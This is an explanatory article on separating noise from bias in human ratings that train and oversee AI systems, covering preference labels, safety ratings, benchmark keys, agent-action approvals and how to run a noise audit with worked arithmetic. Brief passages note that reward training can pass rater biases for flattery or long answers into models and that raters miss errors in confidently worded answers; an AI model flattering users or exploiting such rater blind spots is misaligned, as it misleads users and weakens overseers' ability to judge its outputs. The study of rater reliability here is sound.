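# Separating noise from bias in human judgments used to oversee AI outputs

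## Noise, bias and the human judgments that steer AI

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. A rater reads an output (an answer, a piece of code, or an action that an AI agent proposes) and scores it, compares it with another, or approves it. These judgments affect what models learn and which models reach the public, and many of them are wrong. Raters who look at the same output may scatter around the right judgment, which is noise, or miss it in the same direction, which is bias. Asking more people reduces noise but doesn't correct a bias they share.

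The framework comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They wrote mostly about judges, doctors and underwriters. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* describes an insurance company whose executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent on the same case, when the actual difference was closer to 55 percent. The book's definitions also apply to people who rate AI outputs, but they need one correction to account for errors that change direction from one output to the next.

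### Where people judge AI outputs

Preference labels, records of which of two outputs a rater preferred, have the most far-reaching influence of these judgments. Developers use them to build a reward model, which learns to predict human judgments, and then use its scores to train another model. AI systems now produce many of these labels too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that academic work finds AI-made labels about as good as human ones, but that the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

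A second use of human judgments is safety rating, in which raters score how harmful a request or an answer is. Small choices about which raters to include can change the verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dropped the raters whose answers were least consistent from a set of harm ratings. This flipped the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of the prompts and moved mean ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

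People also write the answer keys for many benchmarks, so a model's score depends on what those people thought was correct. For *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had several people label the same everyday questions. Variation between the labelers shifted ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4 percent, and that of human test-takers by almost 10 percent in some cases.

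People also steer AI through approvals, as when a manager reads test results and decides whether to release a model, or a programmer accepts or refuses a coding agent's proposed command. Often only one person decides, and only once. Noise is present here too, since a colleague might have decided otherwise, but nobody can see it from a single judgment.

### One label's route into a model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker Nvidia in enough detail to trace how a label is made. The process starts with a prompt, often one that a real user typed into a chatbot. Two models from a set of 17 each write an answer. Three to five raters independently read both answers. Each rater picks a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, and justifies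 the choice in a sentence or two.

Suppose four raters give +2, +2, +1 and −2. The team keeps the three closest scores, averages them to 1.67 and rounds to +2, so the label is "second answer better". The team discards the comparison if the three closest scores span more than 2 points or if any rater marks both answers as invalid.

The fourth rater's −2 is now gone. That rater may have been careless or may have been the only one who checked the facts, but a filter that selects for agreement removes the score in either case.

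Next comes the reward model. Wang and colleagues start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and add a layer that turns each answer into a single number, its reward r. The standard link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that raters prefer answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

A reward gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

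In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the answers that score higher than the others for the same prompt more likely. No rater reads any of these answers. Training with one of the dataset's reward models raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, so the labels clearly contain useful information, but they also reflect the raters' habits. Lambert warns that common biases in preference data, such as a preference for long answers or flattery, pass easily into the final model.

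Ghafouri and colleagues list three assumptions behind this approach: raters have a preference at all, the task captures it, and combining their answers recovers the truth when they disagree. Whether the third holds is largely a question of arithmetic.

### Five raters, one answer

Suppose the target judgment for an answer, the score that would count as correct, is 5 on a ten-point scale. Five people score the answer 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, for an average of 7.

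The 2-point gap between that average and the target is the shared error. Strictly, an output's shared error is the gap between the target and the average judgment that a large pool of similar raters would give it, but this example uses the five raters to represent that pool. The spread of the scores around 7 is noise, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same output. Bias is the shared error averaged over all outputs, or over a specified kind of output. This example has only one output, so bias equals shared error.

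*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, illustrates the difference between bias and noise with teams of shooters. One team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight. Another team's shots land all over the target. Someone who sees only the back of the target can tell which team's shots are scattered, but not whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Similarly, a noise audit, in which several raters independently judge the same outputs, can measure the raters' noise without knowing the correct judgment, but measuring their shared error requires knowing it.

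The error equation puts both on one scale. Write each rater's error as b + d, where b is the shared error and d is that rater's distance from the group average. Squaring gives

(b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d²

Now average over the raters. The distances d sum to zero, because they are distances from the average, so the middle term drops out:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the scores, and noise² is their variance. In the example, the five errors are −1, +1, +2, +3 and +5, and their squares average 8. The average error, or bias, is 2, so bias contributes 2² = 4 of that 8. Noise² contributes the other 4, because the scores differ from their own average by −3, −1, 0, +1 and +3, and the squares of these differences average 4. Using the average of a very large panel instead of a single rater would shrink the noise contribution toward zero but leave the bias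 contribution at 4.

The equation is simple algebra, and Kahneman called it "completely trivial" when he spoke to Nesterak, but he thought it important because it makes noise as serious as bias. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's claim that reducing noise helps exactly as much as reducing bias "by the same amount". That is true of the squared quantities, but in points on the scale it is true only if noise and bias start out equal. With a bias of 1 and noise of 3, the error is 10. Taking one point off the noise reduces the error to 5, while taking one point off the bias reduces it only to 9. If both are equally hard to reduce, it is better to start with the larger one.

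Squared error also makes assumptions. It treats one 4-point miss as being as bad as sixteen 1-point misses, which suits cases where large errors do most of the damage. It treats overrating and underrating as equally bad, which is plainly wrong for many safety ratings, because calling a dangerous answer harmless usually does more harm than the reverse. It also assumes that a true value exists. In a passage that Hai-Jew quotes, Kahneman and his co-authors say the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments" because error is so hard to define for them. Much of what AI raters do is evaluative. Before anyone can use the equation on a judgment such as a preference between two short stories, someone has to decide what a correct preference would be.

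### When opposite errors average to zero

The raters also score a second answer, which is better than the first but plain, whereas the first was fluent, confident and neatly laid out. The second answer's target score is 7, but the raters underrate it by as much as they overrated the first.

| Answer | Target | Five scores | Average | Shared error | Squared shared error | Noise² | Mean squared error |
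|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7 | +2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Plain | 7 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

An analyst who pools all ten errors from the two answers and applies the error equation once will find a mean squared error of 8 and a bias of 0, and so a "noise²" of 8. Adding more raters will remove only half of this error, even though the calculation makes all of it look like scatter.

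The repair is to apply the equation to each output separately and then average:

total error = average squared shared error + noise

with noise as a variance, averaged over the outputs. For the table, 8 = 4 + 4. The first term has two parts of its own, the squared bias and the variance of the shared errors from output to output. In this example the whole of it is the second part, which is exactly what the pooled calculation mistook for noise. No averaging over raters touches it.

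*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) presents a mathematical model of panels and selection procedures in which each judge's lasting bias depends on features of the thing judged. Part of this bias is common to all judges, part is shared by the members of a panel, and part is the judge's own. The model also includes chance variation from one occasion to the next. Averaging the panel's scores does not remove the first two parts of the bias. As the panel part shows, a shared bias is always shared by some group. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) similarly models human annotators from one cultural milieu as having norms and media habits in common, and their errors stay correlated even after the model subtracts their average bias. A different pool of raters could have a different shared error on the same answer.

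The plain answer deserves to win by 2 points, but the pool of raters prefers the polished one by 2. If one randomly chosen rater scores each answer, the table gives 25 equally likely pairs of scores. The plain answer wins in 5 of them, the polished one wins in 17, and 3 are ties. A preference label from single raters is therefore right one time in five, by luck. Averaging the scores of a thousand raters would make the wrong label more consistent, so the label would almost never be right.

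The numbers in the table are invented, but there is some evidence that raters overrate polished answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer more or less assertively, and raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. This supports the polished row of the table, but it doesn't show whether raters also score plain answers lower than they deserve.

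Hai-Jew quotes the book's point that "the different errors add up; they do not cancel out," which is easiest to see with approvals. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and its reviewers approve 5 of the harmful ones and block 5 harmless ones. They have approved 90 actions, which is the right number, so the approval rate would look correct even though they made ten mistakes. The 5 harmful actions still do damage, and blocking 5 harmless ones adds to the loss instead of offsetting it.

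Reporting the bias separately for polished answers (+2) and plain answers (−2) would expose the problem. But someone would first have to suspect that polish affects the ratings, and there is no obvious limit to the number of features that might mislead raters.

### Kinds of noise

The book also divides noise into three parts. Level noise arises because some raters are more severe overall than others. Pattern noise arises because raters respond differently to particular outputs, beyond their overall severity. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgments of the same output at different times. Sibony and Sunstein illustrate these with two criminal judges in *Noise*, their short summary of the book. One judge is tougher on average (level), each reacts strongly to particular offenses (pattern), and either may be tired on a given day (occasion). They write that pattern noise is in many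 cases the largest of the three.

The parts of noise combine as squares, as bias and noise do. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a commentary for cancer doctors, give the formula as noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², with occasion noise included in the pattern term. The choice between asking raters to score answers and asking them to compare answers depends partly on which part is larger. A rater who marks every answer down by 2 points distorts a table of scores, but this doesn't change which of two answers that rater prefers. Similarly, Arbuzov points out that when the same judges score every model on a leaderboard, a bias that raises all the scores equally cannot change the winner.

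"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not correspond exactly to the psychologist's list of cognitive biases. Wahid and colleagues note that a psychological bias can produce either statistical bias or noise. If every rater likes long answers, the ratings of those answers share an error. But if half the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them, their irrelevant reactions to length produce pattern noise, which averaging over enough raters removes.

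The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a common measure of how well raters agree. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between outputs rather than from raters or chance. It is easy to misread as a measure of accuracy, but the differences between outputs include differences in the error that raters share. If five raters all gave a polished answer a 7 and a better but plainer answer a 5, the ICC would be 1 even though all five had ranked the answers in the wrong order.

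## Deciding what a correct judgment would be

A team can measure noise without an answer key, but to measure bias it first has to decide what the correct judgment is.

A judgment can serve as the correct one without being proven true. The international standards body ISO (1994) defines the "trueness" of a measurement method as how closely the average of many results agrees with "the true or accepted reference value". An accepted value may be one that people have agreed to use, and for many AI outputs that is the only kind available.

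### Three possible targets

The target can be a checkable fact, such as whether the code passes its tests or whether a court case cited in the answer exists. A rater may not know the fact, but somebody could find it out, and a rater who gets it wrong has made a mistake, even if the judgment was sincere.

The correct judgment can also be the one an ideal expert would reach by applying a written standard, meaning someone who knows the subject and the rules and never runs short of time or attention. In content moderation, for example, a moderator who personally finds a post harmless still has to remove it if the company's policy forbids it. The expert has to be ideal because real experts make mistakes and sometimes answer a different question from the one in front of them. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had medical experts and untrained online workers mark which relation a sentence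 expressed between two medical terms. One sentence said only that a physician first identified the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as stating that hemophilia causes the disease, because they knew that it does. The untrained workers read the sentence literally and marked no relation.

The target can also be the spread of views in a named population, such as the adults of one country or the users of one product. In that case, no single answer is correct. For the question "Is this joke offensive?", the target might be that 30 percent of the population find it offensive.

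Suppose 100 raters read a chatbot's answer about headache pills, and 70 of them call it acceptable while 30 don't.

| Target | What the 70–30 split means | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: is the dose in the answer safe? | Either 70 raters are wrong or 30 are | Any judgment that gets the dose wrong |
| Written standard: does the answer follow the company's medical policy? | Some raters misapplied the policy, or the policy is unclear | Any judgment that an ideal expert applying the policy would not make |
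| Population: would the product's users accept the answer? | About 70 percent of them would | A misclick, or a pool of raters unlike the users |

Suppose 70 of 100 users judge a dose acceptable and 30 judge it unacceptable. If the team wants to know whether the dose is safe, and it is, the 30 dissenting votes are mistakes and a majority vote rightly discards them. But if the team wants to know what users think, a majority vote discards information it needs. A panel of five drawn at random from those users would return "acceptable" about 84 percent of the time and "unacceptable" otherwise, and the team couldn't learn from either label that users were split 70–30.

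In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labeling "prescriptive" when raters apply a written standard and "descriptive" when they report their own beliefs. To show how much this choice matters, they randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

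Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 for the group asked for personal feeling, 0.78 for the group given the guidelines and 0.15 for the control group. The control group's short definition evidently did not improve agreement, and people fell back on their own views. The personal-feeling group had followed its instructions, so a manager would have been wrong to blame its low agreement on careless raters.

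High agreement is just as easy to misread. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec warn that raters may share a misunderstanding of the concept. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose researchers pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty argue that more precise guidelines remove disagreement without raising quality, because they force raters to make choices they may not agree with.

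That complaint is fair when guidelines are for describing what people think or what a text means. It is weaker when a company must apply one policy to everybody, because the label isn't meant to record the rater's private belief. Röttger and colleagues concede that even then, guidelines always leave gaps that raters fill with personal judgment.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

A study of mental health advice shows how hard it can be to tell which target raters are aiming at. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, wrote prompts imitating people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The prompts varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 360 responses.

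Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". The boundaries factor covers how clearly a response conveys the AI's limits and advises professional help when the user needs it. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their disagreements. They then scored the responses independently, without knowing which model had written each one.

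The ICC pooled over all factors was 0.269, so only about 27 percent of the variance came from differences between the responses. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 indicates poor agreement. No single factor reached 0.30, and boundaries had the lowest ICC, at 0.087.

Rater C gave a 2 on boundaries to 332 of the 360 responses (92 percent), while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2. In an interview, Rater C said they gave a high score only if a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did. Rater A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

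Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different, defensible clinical philosophies, not because of measurement error. The interviews are good evidence that Rater C applied a consistent standard. But the psychiatrists also had a rubric. On boundaries, it assigns a 2 to a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and, when warranted, a recommendation of professional care. Rater C's reading is close to that text on disclaimers. If a correct judgment is one that follows the rubric, Rater A was probably too generous.

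The rubric also has no level for a response that includes no disclaimer but avoids diagnosis and sends the user to a doctor. Each psychiatrist had to decide which half of the description mattered more, and this may have caused some of their apparent differences in philosophy.

Rater B, another of the psychiatrists, was right that "there's no blood test for a good response", but anyone can check whether a response tells the user that it comes from an AI. Whether it should is a policy question that the developer of a mental health chatbot has to answer anyway. Jafari and colleagues object that settling such cases by discussion would make one expert abandon a clinical philosophy, and that longer calibration risks producing conformity. This is a serious objection if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think. But if the aim is to apply a policy, Rater C can still believe in disclaimers while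 scoring by a rule that doesn't require them, as the moderator does with the harmless post.

The study has two other limits. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from individuals who would have answered differently on another day. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of its two harm scales. In the rubric, 5 is the safest score, but the results section describes higher scores as more harmful. The boundaries result doesn't depend on those scales. The finding that disagreement was especially high for suicide and self-harm is less secure, because it averages over all eight factors, including those two.

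### Would more psychiatrists settle it?

Jafari and colleagues also write that larger pools of raters cannot resolve disagreement this systematic, but whether that's right depends on what question the ratings are meant to settle.

If 70 percent of psychiatrists share Rater A's view and would give a certain response a 4 on boundaries, while 30 percent share Rater C's and would give it a 2, the average score across all psychiatrists is 3.4. The average from a panel of three could easily differ noticeably from 3.4, but a large enough panel will come as close to it as anyone likes. A larger panel can therefore settle what the profession's average view is.

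It doesn't settle whether 3.4 is the right target. No psychiatrist in the example would give that score. If the developer's policy requires an explicit disclaimer and the correct score is therefore 2, the average is 1.4 points too high, however many raters there are. If the policy doesn't require one and the correct score is 4, the average is 0.6 too low. In both cases, averaging turns the disagreement between the two camps into a shared error, and adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

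When the population is the target, the useful result is the 70–30 split itself, and here a team does need a larger pool of raters to estimate it. Three are too few. Even if Jafari and colleagues had drawn their three psychiatrists at random, finding one who held Rater C's standard would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 1 and 91 percent. They actually picked the three for their different backgrounds. They call the study an existence proof, which is about as much as three raters can support, and ask for replication with other panels.

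They recommend having experts state their clinical framework before they start rating, and storing each rating with the framework behind it. This would help whatever the target is, and a developer could then see which scores came from raters who require a disclaimer.

### Is disagreement signal or error?

Aroyo and Welty wrote that disagreement "is not noise but signal". Their raters all marked the same relation in a sentence that described antibiotics as "the first line treatment" for typhus. They split over another sentence, which said that antibiotics were in short supply, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't quite state it. The split is evidence of that vagueness, which would be lost if the sentence were given a single label.

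Plank (2022) gave the idea its current name in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) take the strongest position of the three in *The Consensus Trap*. After reviewing 346 papers, they argue that statistical methods for cleaning labels wrongly treat cultural differences as random error, and that some workers agree only because they risk losing pay if they depart from the expected answer.

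Kraus and Kroll reply that labeling data always contains some plain errors caused by lapses of attention or unclear instructions, and that treating every response as equally valid preserves these errors along with the opinions. They sort tasks by how much the answer depends on the rater. If raters are counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, disagreement means somebody miscounted. When they are identifying sexist language, they draw on their own experience, so a range of answers is expected. Image classification falls in between.

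The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Aroyo and Welty themselves mark workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. Plank excludes attention slips from her definition and lists distinguishing errors from signal as an open challenge. Munir and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts from Chicago in which, in their words, students "consistently underestimated aggression" compared with members of the community. To say the students underestimated aggression is to choose the community's reading as the correct value, which may well be the right choice.

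Kraus and Kroll sort by task, but that doesn't quite replace that choice. Labeling hate speech is one of the most subjective tasks a rater can do, yet a researcher surveying opinion and a platform enforcing its rules need different labels for the same post.

Preference labels show how much depends on what counts as a correct judgment. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public datasets of AI answers and found that raters favored opposite answers in 39 percent of the comparisons in one and 24 percent in the other. They then read samples of these cases and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per case. Differences over length were a likely cause in 38 and 44 percent of the sampled cases, respectively, and ambiguous requests in 20 and 22 percent. For instance, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, it described itself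 as a robust server in one answer and displayed a command prompt in the other. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed or considered unimportant, were a likely cause in 14 and 24 percent.

Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not rater error. It is good evidence that the disagreement has causes, but they inferred those causes from the answers without asking the raters. A preference for long answers is also legitimate only if the label is meant to record taste, and it is an error if the standard requires raters to ignore length.

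### Asking raters for reasons, then asking again

A more direct way to find errors is to ask raters to explain their labels and later ask whether they still accept their explanations. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label but had to give a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counted as an error if every rater who had chosen it now rejected their own reason for it.

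In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. One rater had answered "true", one "false" and two "open". On rereading, the raters who had answered "true" and "false" rejected their own reasons. The only answer left was "open", because a minimum price does not determine the maximum.

Over the whole set, raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons. The number of distinct labels fell from 878 to 749, so about 15 percent of them were errors by this test. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The sentence pairs still had 1.5 labels each on average, and raters were prepared to defend this remaining variation.

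The 15 percent isn't a general error rate, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues deliberately chose sentence pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on. Some raters may also have changed their minds because a colleague's reason persuaded them, rather than because they noticed a mistake. The method also takes a lot of time. Each rater spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, which comes to roughly 20 minutes per sentence pair when all the raters' time is added together.

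Counting votes takes less work but is less effective. An earlier project had collected 100 votes on each of these sentence pairs. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues used those votes to pick out the 100 most suspicious labels, 35 were real errors. When they used the other three raters' opinions of the reasons instead, 47 were. About 15 would be expected by chance. GPT-4, now long out of date, found 46 when it could read the reasons. A rare label may be a mistake or an unusual but sound reading, and you can't tell which from a vote count.

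Statistical methods use patterns in the labels instead of raters' reasons. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to discard noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. It recovered the true labels better than standard methods of combining labels, but the test used synthetic data, for which the researchers had set the true labels themselves. Its users also have to know which background traits matter. Age or nationality might predict who finds a joke offensive, but neither is likely to have revealed that Rater C wanted an explicit disclaimer.

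A consistent pattern is not necessarily a legitimate one either. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that the four raters in the sentence study had recognizable habits. One chose "open" most often, and another chose "false" most often. Such a habit could come from a considered view of how strictly to read, or from an unnoticed misunderstanding of the instructions.

Rechecking has the same limitation, because it catches only the errors that raters recognize on a second look. The medical experts who read a cause into the hemophilia sentence might have stood by their labels a month later, since what they believed about the disease was true. Only someone who compared their labels with the wording of the sentence could have told them that they had answered the wrong question.

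## Running a noise audit on a group of raters

The best-known noise audit is the one at the insurance company whose underwriters disagreed so much. The company's own staff wrote realistic cases, such as a financial firm seeking cover against fraud, and about 50 underwriters read them and set premiums. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman says he asked the executives how much they expected the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters to differ, as a percentage of the average of the two premiums.

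If two premiums average $10,000, the 10 percent difference the insurer's managers expected would put them at $9,500 and $10,500. The actual median difference was 55 percent, which would put them at $7,250 and $12,750. The company's claims adjusters differed somewhat less, by a median of 43 percent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). The same review reports that 828 executives from various industries also gave a median guess of 10 percent, so the insurer's managers weren't unusually naive.

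The executives accepted the result because, Kahneman said on the podcast People I (Mostly) Admire, their own people had created the materials and run the experiment. Estimates of what the noise cost are much less certain than the measurement of the noise. The book quotes one executive's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while Kahneman said on the podcast that it was probably over a billion.

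### The procedure

A company that rates AI outputs can copy this design with a few changes. It can take cases from its logs of real outputs instead of inventing them. A random sample from the logs shows how much raters disagree on ordinary work, but it will contain few of the outputs that matter most. If 1 output in 200 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The auditor should draw a separate sample of rare, high-stakes outputs, such as answers to suicidal users or commands that would delete a database. It's best to report the two samples separately. If the auditor pools them, they should weight each by its share of real traffic.

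Every rater then judges every output alone. Organizations most like to skip this step. Kahneman told the podcast about a university where one person graded an applicant's essay, wrote the grade on the front page and passed the essay to a colleague. A psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back. The staff replied that they had stopped doing that because "there was so much disagreement."

The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a practical guide, recommends having participants work separately but at the same time. It also suggests promising them anonymity and calling the exercise a "decision making study". Raters who know the audit is measuring their disagreements may take more care than usual, and the audit will then understate the noise in their normal work. Each rater should also get the outputs in a different random order. Otherwise they all reach the same outputs when they're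 tired, and the effects of fatigue look like a property of those outputs.

The auditor hides which model wrote each output and removes clues to its identity, such as the model's name in an answer. Raters who know the source may score its reputation instead of the answer, and if they all admire the developer, the audit won't detect their shared error. If some raters normally see the model's name in their work, the auditor could show it to them on a random half of the outputs to measure how much it affects their scores.

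Raters should score some outputs twice, with the repeats unannounced and mixed in with new outputs. The gap has to be long enough for raters to forget their earlier scores. People remember strange or upsetting answers longer than routine ones, and a rater who recognizes an output may repeat the old score, so repeats tend to understate occasion noise.

Before anyone sees the results, the auditor asks managers to write down how much they expect raters to disagree, which makes it harder to say afterwards that everybody knew. For a ten-point scale, it is better to ask how many points apart two raters will be on average than to use the insurer's percentage. The percentage makes sense for dollars, but on this scale it would be 67 percent for ratings of 1 and 2 and only 11 percent for 9 and 10. For labels, the auditor can ask how many outputs in 100 two raters will label differently. Still, Kahneman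 warns in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that people who see such results tend to be surprised, agree that they should do something, and then do nothing unless there is a strong push to act.

Finally, the auditor splits the variance.

### Splitting the error in twelve scores

Suppose three raters score four answers, and someone has already established the target for each.

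| Answer | Target | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Subtracting the targets from the scores gives the errors. Rater A's are +3, +1, +3 and +1, Rater B's are 0, +2, 0 and +2, and Rater C's are all 0. The squared errors add up to 20 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C. The total is 28, and dividing it by the twelve scores gives a mean squared error of 2.33.

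For the bias, average the twelve errors without squaring them. They sum to 12, so the bias is 1, and bias² is 1.

Level noise comes from each rater's average error, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. These differ from the overall average of 1 by +1, 0 and −1. The squares of those differences average 0.67, which is level noise².

Pattern noise is what remains after removing each rater's average error. A's errors differ from A's average of 2 by +1, −1, +1 and −1. B's differ from B's average of 1 by −1, +1, −1 and +1. C has nothing left. The eight nonzero remainders each have a square of 1, so the average over all twelve scores is 8/12, or 0.67. Altogether, apart from rounding:

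mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + pattern noise²

2.33 = 1 + 0.67 + 0.67

The sum has only three terms because the raters' average is exactly 1 point too high on every answer. If the shared error varied from answer to answer, as it did with the polished and plain answers, its variance would be a fourth term. The auditor would also have to subtract each answer's average error before calculating pattern noise.

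An auditor can calculate both kinds of noise without the target column. The raters' average scores still differ from the overall average of 6 by +1, 0 and −1, and the remainders stay the same. The auditor can also tell a manager who predicted a typical gap of half a point that two raters differ by 1.67 points on average.

The bias is gone, though, and so is any way of knowing who is right. C, the only accurate rater, looks too severe. An auditor who "corrected" the raters' levels by moving everyone to the group average would add 1 point to each of C's scores and make all four of them wrong. (Total error would still fall, from 2.33 to 1.67, because the adjustment removes the level noise.)

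If the targets were 9, 7, 5 and 3, the same twelve scores would contain the same noise, but the raters would have ranked the answers in reverse order. Their mean squared error would be 21.33, of which only 1.33 would be noise.

### What repeats add

Rater A gave the first answer a 5, which is 1 point higher than you would expect from A's general leniency and the answer's average score. A may like that kind of answer and would give it a 5 every time, or A may usually give it a 4 and happened to be in a good mood. A single score fits both explanations, so you can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise in a table with one score per cell. This is why Wahid and colleagues' formula for noise has no separate term for occasion noise.

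The auditor can separate occasion noise from stable pattern noise by having the same raters judge the same outputs twice. Both judgments contain occasion noise, so the average squared difference between them is twice the occasion noise². If the raters' two scores match on half of the repeated outputs and differ by 1 point on the other half, the average squared difference is 0.5 and occasion noise² is 0.25. Subtracting this from the combined figure gives stable pattern noise².

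Raters should score the repeated items on a different day. If a rater does the whole audit in one sitting while in a bad mood, all of that rater's scores may drop together, which looks like level noise.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) illustrates why a noise audit needs repeat rulings. Under "free" adjudication, one of two wargaming methods it tested, an AI judge, Opus, contradicted itself on about 14 to 17 percent of the submissions when it ruled on them again. Replacing Opus with another AI judge added only about 3 percentage points of disagreement. Anyone who had compared the two judges' rulings only once would have mistaken Opus's inconsistency for a difference between the judges. The repeats weren't fully independent, because the researchers accidentally started each repeat run twice and the two copies saw some of each other's rulings.

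Relying on repeats alone is the opposite mistake. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated AI models scoring requests written by learners of English. When the same model scored the same requests five times with the same prompt, agreement between the scores was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single score fell to 0.74 once differences between models and prompts counted as error. Similarly, a company that asks one person to score everything twice can measure occasion noise, but not how much a colleague's scores would differ.

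### From three raters to the whole pool

The noise figures of 0.67 describe only raters A, B and C, but an auditor usually wants to know about the larger pool of people who could have done the rating. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats both the raters and the outputs as samples from wider populations. It estimates how much variance each source would contribute in those populations. These estimates are called variance components.

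Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the standard formulas. They start with three "mean squares", which for the twelve scores are:

outputs: 3 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / (4 − 1) = 20

raters: 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) / (3 − 1) = 4

remainder: 8 / [(4 − 1) × (3 − 1)] = 1.33

The parentheses in the first two lines contain the squared distances of the answers' averages and the raters' averages from 6. Each calculation divides by less than the full count because scores always lie closer to their own sample's averages than to those of the whole population. The components follow:

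pattern and occasion noise² together = 1.33

level noise² = (4 − 1.33) / 4 = 0.67

variance between outputs = (20 − 1.33) / 3 = 6.22

The subtraction is necessary because a rater's average over only four answers still contains pattern noise that hasn't canceled out. The estimate of level noise² happens to stay at 0.67, but the one for pattern and occasion noise has doubled, so total noise² in the pool is about 2, not 1.33. The ICC, the outputs' share of the total variance, is 6.22 / 8.22, or 0.76. The same components can also help set the size of a rating panel.

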